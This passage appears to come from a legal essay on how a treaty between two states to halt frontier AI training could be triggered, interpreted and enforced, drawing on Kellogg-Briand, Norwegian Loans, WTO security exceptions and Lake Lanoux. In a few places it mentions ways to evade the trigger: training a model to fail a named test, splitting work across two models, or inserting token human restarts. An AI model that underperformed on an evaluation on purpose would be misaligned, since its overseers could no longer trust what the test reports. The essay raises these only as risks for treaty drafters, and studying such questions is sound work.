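If A is wrong about the trigger, it loses only the months of training it gave up, because the clause binds both states at the same moment or not at all. A different response could have put A in breach. For example, if the agreement also required the two states to exchange test logs and A had withheld its own in retaliation, A would have broken that promise without an excuse.

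A mistake about B's conduct is more dangerous. If B really had paused, A must stop training and make reparation. Adequate reparation is hard to envisage, since B's complaint would be that A now has a more capable model, and compensation wouldn't remove it. B could also treat A's training as a material breach, terminate the agreement and lawfully start training too, in which case a misread electricity bill would have ended a working halt.

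Even if A is right on both points, it has to justify its response. It has a fairly good case on proportionality. The Commission thinks a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach, and A could point to the symmetry that the Air Services tribunal approved. That argument would be weaker if A trained on a much larger scale than B. A would also have to show that it wanted B to stop, perhaps by promising to halt again on the day B did. If A used B's breach to catch up or pull ahead, the measure would have the wrong purpose.

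The main difficulty is that resuming training is hard to reverse. The United States could have let Air France fly to Los Angeles again the day after the dispute ended, and the two countries' airlines would have been roughly where they started. But if A resumes training, B gives in after four months and A halts again, A still has the new model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and its researchers still know what they found out while building it. A could offer to delete the weights, but B would have no good way to check that no copy survived.

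A's best reply is that Article 49 refers to resuming performance of the obligation, and A can resume a halt at any time. The Commission gave this argument some support in its July 2001 draft, where it acknowledged that a measure may unavoidably cause damage that a state cannot reverse later, even though the state can resume compliance. The final commentary omits that sentence but keeps the statement that countermeasures should not create new situations that nobody can rectify, whatever the other state does in response. The existence of a more capable model seems to be such a situation, particularly under an agreement meant to prevent such models.

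A state with several lawful and effective measures available should choose one that lets it resume its obligations later. This duty is not absolute, but A would have to explain why nothing milder would work. A could stop chip sales or suspend some other benefit it owes B by treaty. It could also assemble the chips and data for a training run and announce a date, without starting the run. In the Danube case, the Court held by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to proceed with its substitute works before it diverted the river. Preparing a run would put pressure on B without producing a model, although B could lawfully prepare one too.

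Suspending the agreement for material breach doesn't avoid the difficulty. The Vienna Convention also forbids a state from doing anything during a suspension that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force, and the Commission took its reversibility rule from that provision. Terminating the agreement does avoid the difficulty, because there would be no halt left to resume. But it would also release B, so A would lose the agreement it was trying to enforce.

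If a third state, C, has also joined the halt and is complying, A's resumed training would break its promise to C too, and a countermeasure against B does not excuse that. Article 60 suits this case better. It lets each party suspend the treaty for itself if one party's material breach radically changes the position of every other party. A halt on frontier training probably qualifies, since one state that keeps training can get ahead of all the others. But each party would have to decide for itself whether B had committed a material breach, and if A suspended the treaty and was wrong about B, its training would put it in breach towards C as well as B.

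## The view that a state's own reading is final

According to the International Law Commission, a state that retaliates on its own reading of a treaty does so at its own risk, because the reading may turn out to be wrong. Some governments have denied that anyone else can find them wrong on matters of their own security. On this view, a state's own reading settles the matter for the other side too. Leo Gross called this auto-decision, to distinguish it from auto-interpretation.

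### The case for finality

The United States made this case most recently in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a paper for the World Trade Organization (WTO) that deals partly with trade restrictions that members justify on security grounds. The United States argues that states owe only what they have agreed to, and that WTO members agreed to leave judgments on essential security "to governments, not adjudicators". It adds that a member will not give up a measure it believes its security requires, and should not be expected to. Since a ruling would not change that member's mind, the United States considers litigation "futile" and says it draws a trade body into political disputes.

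Defenders of finality also argue that governments would refuse to join a treaty that took this judgment away from them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Lauterpacht (1957), an opponent of finality, whose *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* recorded that India and South Africa had replaced their acceptances of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction with new ones that gave them the last word on which disputes were domestic. Lauterpacht also thought that France would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without similar wording. But in a United Nations survey of more than two hundred treaties on settling disputes, Lauterpacht found perhaps six that reserved such a right. So states often sign treaties without this right, though they may give it up more readily in a dispute over a debt than in one over their survival.

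The consent argument is weaker than it looks because it applies to both states. If state B owes only what it has agreed to, state A's reading cannot bind B unless B agreed that it would. A therefore needs a treaty provision that makes its reading final, and a general appeal to sovereignty is not enough. The futility argument is a prediction about whether states will comply with rulings. It may well be correct, but a government that ignores a ruling can still be in breach.

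### Self-defence under the Kellogg-Briand Pact

Fifteen governments signed the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War (Kellogg-Briand Pact)* (1928), renouncing war "as an instrument of national policy" and promising to settle disputes only by peaceful means. The text does not mention self-defence, which the parties dealt with in diplomatic notes that Sellars describes as essentially reservations. The parties set up no body to decide who had broken the treaty.

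France had wanted assurances on the point. Borchard (1929) records that the US Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, accepted the French interpretation in a speech in April 1928 and put it into a note to the other governments in June. In the copy for London, *Mr. Atherton to Sir Austen Chamberlain* (Atherton, 1928), Kellogg called self-defence a right "implicit in every treaty" and wrote that each nation "alone is competent to decide whether circumstances require recourse to war in self-defence".

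Kellogg also refused to define self-defence, because unscrupulous governments could too easily "mould events to accord with an agreed definition". The same risk applies to halt conditions. If A and B define their trigger as a model passing a named test, a company can train its model to fail that test, or divide the work between two models so that neither passes alone.

But the note supports finality less than its famous sentence suggests. Kellogg expected the world to "applaud and not condemn" a nation with a good case, so he assumed that other governments would judge the case too. He also wrote that a state that went to war in violation of the Locarno treaties, the 1925 agreements on security in western Europe, would also break the new Pact, and that this would automatically release the other parties from their obligations under it. To act on that release, the other parties would have to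 decide for themselves that the war was not self-defence, which they could not do if the attacker's own judgment were final.

At Nuremberg after the Second World War, German leaders stood trial on charges that included the invasion of Norway in April 1940. Their lawyers argued that Germany had needed to forestall an Allied landing, and that the 1928 reservations made Germany's own judgment of that need conclusive. The tribunal answered that whether a war was really defensive "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if anyone is ever to enforce international law (text reproduced on the history website PHDN). The judges then checked the claimed need against German naval records. According to an entry of 23 March 1940, the navy did not expect a mass British move into Norwegian waters at the time, and according to another three days later, it did not consider a British landing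 serious. The Allies did have a plan to occupy Norwegian ports, but the tribunal found that Germany had invaded to gain bases against Britain and France.

The International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which tried Japanese leaders in Tokyo, stated the rule more exactly. According to its *Obligations Assumed and Rights Acquired by Japan*, a state facing an impending attack may judge "for itself in the first instance" whether to use force, but may not make the final decision. If states could, the judges reasoned, the Pact would have been "an empty gesture".

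The victors set up both tribunals, and a defender of finality can fairly object that no state had agreed in 1928 to let such a body review its wars. The Nuremberg judges could read the German navy's diaries only because Germany had lost, and A and B would have no comparable access to each other's files. But the Tokyo argument about the empty gesture doesn't depend on who won. If an attacker's word had been final, any government could have complied with the Pact by calling its war defensive.

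### "As determined by the United States of America"

When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, the Senate insisted on excluding matters essentially within American domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". If a foreign government sued, the United States could end the case by declaring the subject domestic. France used similar wording, "as understood by the Government of the French Republic".

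The French wording came before the Court in the Norwegian Loans case, in which France sued Norway on behalf of French bondholders who wanted repayment in gold. Norway's own acceptance had no such reservation, but acceptances are reciprocal, so Norway could rely on France's reservation and declared the loans a domestic matter. The Court accepted this in 1957 and dismissed the case. Neither party had challenged the reservation, and the majority did not decide whether it was valid.

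Lauterpacht agreed that the Court had no jurisdiction but thought that the whole French acceptance was invalid. Under the Court's Statute, the judges decide any dispute about their jurisdiction, and here one of the parties had taken that decision for itself. His second objection, which did not depend on the Court's own rules, was that France had accepted an obligation only to the extent that it alone considered itself bound, and "[t]his means that it has undertaken no obligation." The word "domestic" did not limit France much. Most disputes concern something that a state did on its own territory or under its own laws, so a government can plausibly describe almost any dispute as domestic.

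Governments that used these formulas replied that they would invoke them in good faith. Lauterpacht wrote in a 1953 report to the International Law Commission that this was enough. By 1957 he had concluded that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only "when room is left for an impartial finding" on whether a state has complied, and that the reservation left no room for such a finding.

Lauterpacht held that an ordinary treaty binds its parties even without a court, because "the object of the obligation is determined" by the text and neither side has a right to make determinations that bind the other. A promise to halt when a model can do most AI research is therefore a real obligation even if no judge will ever apply it. But if each state promises to halt only when it considers that a model has reached that point, Lauterpacht's objection applies in full.

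The American wording came before the Court in Interhandel, which Switzerland brought over shares that the United States had seized during the Second World War. In 1959 the Court avoided ruling on the reservation and dismissed the Swiss claim because the company had not exhausted its remedies in American courts. Lauterpacht argued in dissent that the American acceptance, too, had no legal force, but the Court has never settled the point.

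Reciprocity did more than Lauterpacht's criticism to make the formula unattractive. The formula in France's own acceptance had prevented it from recovering its citizens' money, and in 1959 France replaced that acceptance with one that left the formula out. In 1960 the United States dropped a case against Bulgaria over an airliner that Bulgarian fighters had shot down, after Bulgaria relied on the American reservation. If A reserves the right to decide for itself what a halt agreement requires of it, B will normally get the same right.

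### Security exceptions

Many treaties let a state depart from its obligations to protect its security. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice interpreted such an exception in a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The Court contrasted this wording with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world's main treaty on trade in goods, which covers action that a state "considers necessary". Because the 1956 exception lacked the word "considers", the Court decided for itself whether the American measures were necessary. It found that neither the mining of Nicaraguan ports nor the American trade embargo of 1985 was necessary.

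The comparison suggested that the extra words "it considers" would have prevented the judges from reviewing the state's decision, but the Court did not have to decide that. It came closer to deciding it in Djibouti v. France (2008). Djibouti had asked for the French file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead in Djibouti in 1995. A 1986 convention allowed France to refuse legal assistance if it "considers" that assisting would probably harm its security or other essential interests. France argued that this was for France alone to judge. The Court accepted that the clause gave France very considerable discretion, but held that France still had to use it in good faith and for a reason the clause permitted. The French investigating judge had refused because intelligence documents appeared throughout the file, which was a permitted reason. France still broke the convention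 because it did not give Djibouti its reasons, as another article required.

This is compatible with Lauterpacht's view that nobody can review good faith under a self-judging clause, though it looks like a rejection. France had agreed to let the Court hear Djibouti's case, and the word "considers" applied only to an exception in the convention. In Norwegian Loans, by contrast, the self-judging words applied to the Court's own power to hear the dispute.

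A WTO panel first ruled on Article XXI in Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the exception for action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" and argued that the panel could not examine its claim. The panel held that the words "it considers" let Russia judge what action was necessary, but that whether an emergency existed was a question of fact for the panel. It reasoned that if states could decide that as well, the article's list of circumstances would not limit them.

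The panel also applied a light test of good faith to Russia's own judgment. A state can largely define its essential security interests, but it must state them clearly enough, and its measures must be plausibly related to them. Russia successfully invoked the exception because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. A state can therefore keep considerable freedom to judge its own security interests even under outside review.

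The United States lost the US – Steel and Aluminium cases (2022). In 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that excess production worldwide threatened industries its security depended on. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be comparable in gravity to war, and that global overcapacity was not. The United States rejected their authority to decide this and appealed to an appeals body that no longer had any members, so the rulings never became binding.

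In its March 2026 paper, the United States asked WTO members to adopt a binding interpretation that would reverse the panels on both points. Each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and "whether one of the required circumstances in the sub-paragraphs is present". A panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. In testimony to Congress, Shaw (2026) described the United States as reasserting that the exception was always meant to be self-judging. That may be right, but by seeking a binding interpretation the United States accepts that its own reading does not yet bind the other members. Three quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, would have to approve the interpretation. The WTO's founding agreement also forbids members to use interpretations to get around the stricter rules on amendment, and opponents could argue that the proposal does this.

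The Biden administration had offered other countries a remedy in return. According to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), the United States suggested in December 2024 that a member hurt by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint, a claim that it has lost an expected benefit even if nobody has broken a rule. Such a complaint can lead to a rebalancing of trade concessions, so the state would keep the last word on its security but might lose some concessions from other members. The Trump administration's 2026 paper does not mention this remedy.

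Critics mostly object to what would happen if every member had the same right. *WTO in the Age of Trump*, published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, warns of a "free pass" for trade restrictions. In *WTO*, a comparison of the main reform proposals, Kanth (2026) quotes an unnamed official who thought the change would "justify any action by Washington". China complained of "abuse of security exceptions" in its own paper, without naming the United States.

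The proposal is unlikely to be adopted soon. The Centre for European Reform (2026) judged the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé a failure, and the disagreements went well beyond security. In October, WTO (2026) reported that members still differed on whether to revisit existing rules at all. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) gives the next ministerial conference, in 2028, as the target for some kind of outcome. Until members agree to change Article XXI, its wording will stay the same and its meaning will remain in dispute.

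### Leaving when a state "decides" that it must

Arms control treaties address threats to a state's survival by letting it withdraw. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground, a party may withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 uses the same formula, but also requires the party to notify the UN Security Council and state what the events are. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a similar clause in 2002.

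The verb "decides" gives the judgment to the withdrawing state. Other governments can still argue that the events were not extraordinary or had nothing to do with the treaty. When North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, Russia and the United States questioned whether its reasons met the test. But neither treaty gives anyone the power to stop a withdrawal on that ground.

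These clauses come closer to finality than anything in the 1928 notes or the 1946 reservation, and they do less damage to the treaty. The state must announce its departure, and it remains bound until the notice period ends. It cannot stay in the treaty and benefit from the other parties' restraint while quietly deciding that its own obligations do not apply. Because the departure is announced, the other parties know about it and can consider leaving too.

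### Three ways to word the halt

A and B could write their agreement's trigger in any of three ways, and the choice would change what each had promised.

| Each party shall halt frontier training... | When the duty begins | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "if a model can carry out most AI research without human help" | When a model can in fact do so | Evidence of what the model could do |
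| "if it considers that a model can" do so | When that party's government holds that view | Evidence that the government held the view, or dishonestly denied it, and went on training |
| "if it decides that a model can" do so | When that party's government takes the decision | A decision followed by more training, or perhaps proof that the government put off deciding in bad faith |

Suppose A's technical advisers tell ministers in April that a model has finished 60 of the 100 research tasks unaided. If the advisers are right, A must halt under the plain "if", whatever the ministers believe. Under "if it considers", A must halt only if the ministers accept the advice. They can honestly reject it, or avoid having to judge it by never asking for it. Under "if it decides", even ministers who accept the advice could schedule a formal review for September and keep training until then. B could accuse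 them of bad faith but would have trouble proving that the review was too slow.

The self-judging versions also allow one party to be bound to halt while the other is not, whereas the plain "if" binds both at once. Under "if it considers", A's honest conclusion that the trigger has occurred binds only A. B, which may have looked at the same evidence less carefully, goes on training, so the more candid government stops first. The parties could avoid this by agreeing that both must halt once either decides the trigger has occurred, but then each could stop the other's research whenever it liked.

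B would also find it harder to justify countermeasures, which require an actual breach. Under the plain "if", B could rely on its own evidence about A's model, whereas under the other two versions it would need evidence of what A's ministers thought or had decided, such as a leaked memo.

The security exceptions and withdrawal clauses also differ from a self-judging halt condition because they leave the obligation in place unless a government acts to escape it. If the trigger is self-judging, A and B have no duty to halt until one of them acts to create it, so a government that wants to keep training can simply do nothing. This is probably the best reason to keep self-judging words out of the trigger, and it holds even if Lauterpacht was wrong that a self-judged obligation is no obligation at all.

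A and B could use the plain "if" for the trigger and "if it decides" for withdrawal. Each state would then still make the final judgment about its own survival, but could act on it only by leaving openly. This answers much of the argument that no state would join without that final say. The notice period would be hard to set. If A gives three months' notice in March, B can spend those months assembling chips and data for its own training run, and both could start in June. A shorter period would leave less time to persuade A to stay.

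## The view that a state's own reading is only a claim

A government can act on its own reading of a treaty without claiming that the reading binds anyone else. Gross (1953), in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*, argued that each state has a right to interpret international law for itself because no authority has general power to say what the law requires in a given dispute. But a state's interpretation is not a decision, and no other state has to accept it.

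Watson (1977), in *Autointerpretation, Competence, and the Continuing Validity of Article 2(7)*, cites Gross for this distinction and quotes a clause that happens to illustrate it. Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, the Council could not make a recommendation on a dispute if one party claimed that the dispute was a domestic matter and the Council found that it was. The party's claim was an auto-interpretation, and the Council's finding was a decision. The corresponding clause of the UN Charter does not specify who makes the finding.

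Suppose the model that needed fifteen restarts belongs to B. A regards a restart as routine maintenance, so it believes that both states must halt. B regards a restart as human help and carries on. Both governments are acting in good faith, and neither gives way. On Gross's view, each may hold its reading and tell the other so. If A wrote that B must stop because the trigger "has now been determined", A would have moved from auto-interpretation to auto-decision. B would be doing the same if it declared the matter closed because its own ministry had reviewed the logs, and neither statement would change what the agreement requires.

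### The state as an organ of the law

Gross's essay appeared in the University of California Press's *Law and Politics in the World Community*, a collection on Hans Kelsen's legal theory. The word "organs" in its title is Kelsen's term for people or bodies that act for a legal order, such as judges and bailiffs. Kelsen thought of law as an order that attaches sanctions to wrongs. Inside a modern state, courts find the wrong and officials apply the sanction. General international law has no such specialists, so the injured state itself finds that another state has broken the law and applies the sanction, which for Kelsen meant a reprisal or a war. Kelsen compared this to early societies in which a victim's family avenged a killing, and held that the avenger acted on behalf of the whole legal community.

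This doesn't make the injured state's opinion conclusive. Mitchell argues in *International Law as a Coercive Order* that enforcement against states was the hardest thing Kelsen's theory had to explain. Kelsen answered that a sanction can be valid even if the state that suffers it protests, but only if the basic norm of the legal order supports it. Neither a sincere accusation nor a sincere denial is therefore enough to settle whether a sanction is lawful.

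Calling states organs still raises a puzzle. As Berner explains, Kelsen thought that scholars could only list a rule's possible meanings, whereas judges and officials choose one and so make law for the case. If A is an organ when it finds that B has broken the agreement, A seems to be making law in this way. But B is an organ too, and it finds no breach. They can't both have made the law for the same case. Under Gross's distinction, states have less power than a court, so there is no contradiction.

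The Egyptian jurist Georges Abi-Saab discussed auto-interpretation in lectures at The Hague in 1987 and in a 1995 essay, which linked it to the way international disputes form. *Self-reference in International Law*, which cites the lectures, describes diverging legal perspectives as "equally valid" where they coexist without general organs. That seems too generous for a treaty like A and B's. Both governments may be entitled to their views, but they made one promise, which cannot both require B to halt and leave B free to train.

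### A lake in the Pyrenees

Four years after Gross's essay, the arbitral tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) took much the same position in a dispute about water. One of its five arbitrators, Paul Reuter, later dissented in the Air Services case.

The lake lies on the French side of the Pyrenees and drains into the River Carol, which crosses into Spain and irrigates farmland there. Électricité de France, the French power company, wanted to build a dam that would raise the lake's capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres. The company would send the water north through turbines to the Ariège, whose waters reach the Atlantic, and return an equal quantity to the Carol through a tunnel before the river reached Spain. Spain read an 1866 border treaty and its Additional Act as requiring Spanish agreement before any work began. France read them as requiring notice and proper attention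 to Spanish interests, but not consent. France resumed work on 3 April 1956, more than seven months before the two governments signed their arbitration agreement. By the date of the award, the works were largely complete, but France had not yet diverted any water.

The tribunal found for France. In paragraph 16 it wrote that each state must assess "in a reasonable manner and in good faith" the situations and rules that may involve it in disputes. If its assessment contradicts another state's, the two normally negotiate or go to a third party. But a state is "never obliged to suspend the exercise of its jurisdiction because of the dispute", unless it has promised to. If it carries on and has exceeded its rights, it may be liable. The arbitrators thought that Spain's argument, taken to its limit, would either paralyse governments whenever they disagreed or send every dispute to a third party,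 and they found no support for either result in practice. They also said that a duty to obtain prior agreement amounts to a veto, and that they would accept such a duty only on clear and convincing evidence.

France had made a promise to suspend. In February 1949 the two governments had set up a commission of engineers to study the lake, on the understanding that the "present state of affairs" would not change until both decided otherwise. They disagreed about what this meant. France sometimes thought it only had to keep an equivalent flow in the Carol, and sometimes that it only had to avoid diverting the water. Spain thought the promise covered any work connected with the project, however remotely, and in 1950 it suggested that even installing water-measuring equipment was a breach. The tribunal described the good faith of both sides as "absolutely unchallenged". It held that the promise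 could last only as long as the commission did, so it never decided what the promise covered. The engineers met in 1949, made no useful progress for years, and finally failed in August 1955.

Under the award, a state's own assessment does not settle what it may do. France had assured Spain that the final scheme could cause no harm, but the tribunal held that this did not release France from any of its duties under the Additional Act. Spain was the sole judge of its own interests and could insist on being told about the works. France then had to give those interests a reasonable place in its plans. The arbitrators checked whether it had done so against the record of the talks, in which France first offered compensation, then the return of some of the water, and then the return of all of it, with a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres a year. Under a later *Agreement Between the Government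 of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, the electricity company must return as much water as the natural flow it diverts.

A and B should be careful about relying on the award, because France and Spain had signed a general arbitration treaty in 1929. The tribunal cited the proceedings as an example of how its rules work. France was free to build, but it knew Spain could take the dispute to arbitrators. B would have the same freedom but much less reason to expect a ruling.

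### Training continues while the parties disagree

Unless the treaty between A and B says otherwise, A's protest does not oblige B to pause training, even during talks. If a training run takes four months and the talks take six, B will have finished one run and started another before the talks end.

B's duty to halt comes from the trigger, though, and the dispute does not postpone it. If B's model in fact met the condition in March, B has been in breach since March. The Lake Lanoux rule means only that A's disagreement does not create a separate duty for B to stop.

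The rule also gives a government that suspects the trigger has been met some reason to keep quiet. The halt binds both states at once, so if A announces that the trigger has occurred, it is saying that it must stop too. If A then continues training, B can use the announcement as evidence of A's breach, unless A can justify the training as a countermeasure. If both governments keep quiet, there may be no dispute, even though both continue training and each privately thinks both programmes are unlawful.

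A and B could use the exception for promises by agreeing that if either gives notice that the trigger has occurred, both will pause for sixty days. A party could misuse this to delay its rival, but it would have to pause too, and if each may give notice only once a year, the pauses can total at most 120 days a year. The 1949 promise shows that the clause should also list the activities that must stop and give an end date. A broad phrase like "the present state of affairs" would lead to another argument like the one about measuring equipment. A and B would probably argue about safety tests or small experimental runs. As for the end date, the arbitrators regarded temporary restraint during negotiations as normal, but they would not presume that it lasts until the parties agree, because a state that accepted such a term would have given up its right to negotiate.

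### What good faith rules out

If a state could adopt any reading it liked, the treaty would give the other party little protection. States must therefore interpret in good faith, which is easier to illustrate than to define, as Cheng notes in *General Principles Of Law as Applied by International Courts and Tribunals* (1987). The simplest violation is for a government to state a finding it does not believe. If B's testers report 75 unaided tasks and B tells A that there were 40, B is lying about the facts rather than interpreting the treaty.

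Good faith also rules out a reading that would make the treaty illusory or leave a party free to choose whether to keep its promise. B could not argue that every model depends on "human help" because people built it, since no model would then meet the trigger. A state also may not respect the letter of a promise while defeating it by what the Permanent Court called "indirect means". Cheng's example is a state that grants foreigners the right to fish in its waters and then uses unreasonable conservation laws to make the right useless in practice. A laboratory in B would be evading the treaty in the same way if it paid somebody to press a restart button once during every task so that no task counted as unaided.

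A state must also be consistent. In a nineteenth-century claim over a ship called the Mechanic, Ecuador could not in good faith deny a principle it had relied on when doing so was to its advantage. If A treats restarts as maintenance when it judges B's model, it has to do the same when it judges its own. This may be the most useful of these limits in practice, because both states have models to judge and each can keep a record of what the other has said.

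None of this settles whether a restart counts as help. Cheng quotes a 1902 ruling that a treaty can only mean what both parties understood by it, but A and B may have signed without any common understanding on this point. Doubtful wording is interpreted against the party that proposed it. If A drafted the phrase "without human help", B can fairly argue that it naturally took the phrase to rule out intervention by an engineer. That is a reason to prefer B's reading, but it doesn't make A's reading dishonest.

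Bad faith is also difficult to prove. Spain worried that the new works would let France cut off the water whenever it chose. The Arbitral Tribunal replied that the law does not presume bad faith, and that no rule forbids a state from acquiring the means to break its promises. B's spare chips and data centres would be such means, so A would have to show what B was doing with them.

### A claim that nobody can overrule

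One objection is that a claim has the same effect as a decision if nobody can overrule it. Zarbiyev quotes Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has "an absolute authority to interpret" the laws is their true maker. If B says that no halt is due, its data centres keep running and A can only protest in writing. Calling B's view a mere claim seems to make no practical difference.

But B's authority is not absolute in Hoadly's sense. B decides what to do, but the law still determines whether B is liable for it. If the arbitrators had accepted Spain's reading in 1957, France would have broken the treaty by carrying on with a nearly finished project, even if it had honestly believed its own reading. If A and B agreed years later to arbitrate, the tribunal could date B's breach from the day the trigger occurred. In the meantime, A may take lawful countermeasures if B really is in breach. A could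 not do so if B's reading were final, because there would be no breach.

B's reading does not bind other states either. *The Structural Principles of the International Legal System* (Talmon, 2012) lists auto-interpretation as one aspect of a decentralised legal order, and illustrates this decentralisation with the International Court of Justice's 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention. Several states had joined that treaty with reservations, statements that excluded some of its terms. The Court said each existing party could appraise a reservation "individually and from its own standpoint". One government could therefore regard the reserving state as a party while another did not.

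If a third state, C, had joined the halt, it too could study the logs and reject B's reading. Under Article 48 of the International Law Commission's articles, an uninjured state may demand that a breach stop if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group it belongs to. A halt agreed among several states would probably qualify. C's view would also be only a claim, so B could answer that C had misread the logs, but B could not insist that its own reading settled the question.

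The reply is convincing about liability, but it protects A less than it protected Spain. France had not yet diverted any water when the arbitrators ruled, so an award against it would have come in time to protect Spain's farmers. A ruling that B should have halted in March would probably come long after B had trained the model the halt was meant to prevent.

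## The case for an independent judge and the record of agreed bodies

A ruling on B's training would be more useful if it came before B finished the model. Hersch Lauterpacht, long before sitting on the Norwegian Loans case, argued in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933) that states should accept obligatory jurisdiction, so that either side could take any legal dispute to a court. Governments mostly declined. Some agreed on a commission, an appeals body or an automatic procedure for a single treaty, but these often failed once a party expected to lose.

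### Why the parties should not decide

The oldest argument for a judge is that people favour themselves. In 1907, delegates at the Hague Peace Conference discussed a permanent arbitration court. Their report, quoted in *Interpretation by Public International Organizations of their Basic Instruments* (1959), recorded that "a man should not be judge and advocate in his own case". The court never opened, because the delegates could not agree on how to appoint its judges. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied the same principle in 1925. The League Council needed unanimity to fix the border between Turkey and Iraq, and the Court advised that the votes of Britain and Turkey would not count towards it.

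Lauterpacht's own argument does not depend on bias. Scobbie's *The Theorist as Judge* traces it to Kelsen, who had taught Lauterpacht. Rules are abstract, so somebody has to decide what a rule requires in each particular case. If only the parties can do this, a disagreement between them may never be settled, however honest they are. A and B are in this position over the fifteen restarts. Lauterpacht concluded that only "agencies other than the parties to the dispute" could make the law certain, and he treated obligatory adjudication as the decisive test of whether law exists.

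A judge might not find an answer in the words "without human help" either, but Lauterpacht held that a court with jurisdiction must still decide. It can draw on general principles of law, such as those common to national legal systems, and it can dismiss a claim that no rule supports. Such a dismissal comes close to the Lotus presumption, which Lauterpacht disliked and thought "often degenerates into a contest" over the burden of proof. If the law gives a poor result, the judges can suggest that the winner voluntarily give up some of what it won.

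Scobbie doubts that judges can be as objective as this theory requires, because legal reasoning is a matter of argument. That is a fair criticism, but A and B could still benefit from an impartial judge who fell short of that standard. They need to know whether to stop training, and a ruling that both had promised to obey would settle that even if it were debatable.

Lauterpacht's other argument is that a debtor who can fix the debt has no legal obligation. In his 1957 opinion on the French loans, he supported this with contract law. The French Civil Code made an obligation void if it depended purely on the will of the person who owed it, and Williston, in his standard American treatise, also denied that a promise was a contract if the promisor could decide what it covered. If a builder promises to do "whatever work I decide is due", the customer has nothing to enforce. Lauterpacht called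 a state's promise in that form a declaration of "political principle and purpose".

Lauterpacht's acceptance in 1957 that an ordinary treaty binds without a court is hard to reconcile with the 1933 test, which most treaties would fail. The later position is easier to defend, since a government can know that it has broken a promise even if nobody has the authority to rule on it. But the contract argument still has some force where the text is vague. If A can choose whether "most AI research" refers to tasks, hours or contribution to progress, and those readings would trigger the halt in March, July and December, A can in practice choose among halt dates up to nine months apart.

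### What governments said in reply

Defenders of finality, among others, usually reply that states accept broad duties because they keep the power to interpret them. A government cannot foresee every case when it signs.

Gross (1962), in *Some Observations on the International Court of Justice*, quotes Britain's 1928 comments to a League of Nations committee preparing for a disarmament conference. The British government thought that an arbitration treaty was useless if the public would not support it after the country lost a case, and that there were some legal questions which "no country could safely submit to arbitration". In 1957 Britain accepted the International Court's jurisdiction but excluded any question that, "in the opinion of the Government", affected national security. Gross objected that the 1928 reasoning makes current public opinion the test of whether a dispute is fit for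 a court.

States have sometimes sent their most sensitive disputes to arbitrators. In 1872 a tribunal in Geneva decided the *Alabama* claims, which the United States had brought against Britain over warships built in British yards for the Confederacy. Gross cites the judge Arnold McNair, who thought the case mattered because both governments believed it touched their honour and vital interests. But the war was over, both sides knew the facts, and Britain could pay the award in money. Submitting a dispute like that is easier than promising to obey a future ruling on an AI model that nobody has built. When governments wrote general rules at The Hague in 1899, they excluded disputes involving honour or vital interests even from the article on commissions of inquiry, which would only establish facts.

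Lauterpacht could be right about what law needs and the British government right about what states will sign, in which case states will have few judges and many obligations that only the parties can interpret. The reply also assumes that a state gives up its own interpretation once it agrees to a judge, which has not always happened.

### A commission that never met

The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania required the three governments to respect human rights and set out a procedure for disputes. If negotiation failed, the dispute went to the heads of the American, British and Soviet missions in the country. If they did not resolve it within two months, either side could send it to a commission with one member from each side and a third, chosen jointly, from another country. If the two sides could not agree on the third member within a month, either could ask the Secretary-General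 of the United Nations to appoint one. The commission would decide by majority, and both sides had to accept its decision as final.

Several of the Allies, including Britain and the United States, accused the governments of Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania of suppressing basic freedoms. The three governments denied that there was any dispute and refused to appoint their commissioners. In October 1949 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether they had to. On 30 March 1950, in *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (First Phase)*, the Court answered by eleven votes to three that disputes existed and that all three governments had to appoint commissioners.

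The Assembly had allowed thirty days for the appointments. When a member of the British parliament asked on 5 April what the government would do, the minister, Kenneth Younger, replied that "[n]o action is appropriate at present" (Hansard, 1950). By the deadline, none of the three had appointed anybody.

The Assembly had also asked whether, in that event, the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway, so that the commission could start work with two members. In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)* (1950), the International Court of Justice held that he could not. The treaties let the Secretary-General act when the parties could not agree on a third member, but did not cover the "much more serious case" of a party that refused to take part at all. Each side would normally appoint its own member first, and the Court read the Secretary-General's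 power strictly because it came only from the parties' agreement.

The Court also thought that two members were not the body the parties had agreed to. The treaties provided for majority decisions, but two people can decide only unanimously, so the Allied commissioner could have blocked any finding. Their decisions also would not have had the moral authority of a full commission's. The three governments were responsible for breaking their treaties, but their breach could not enlarge the Secretary-General's powers. The Court said its duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

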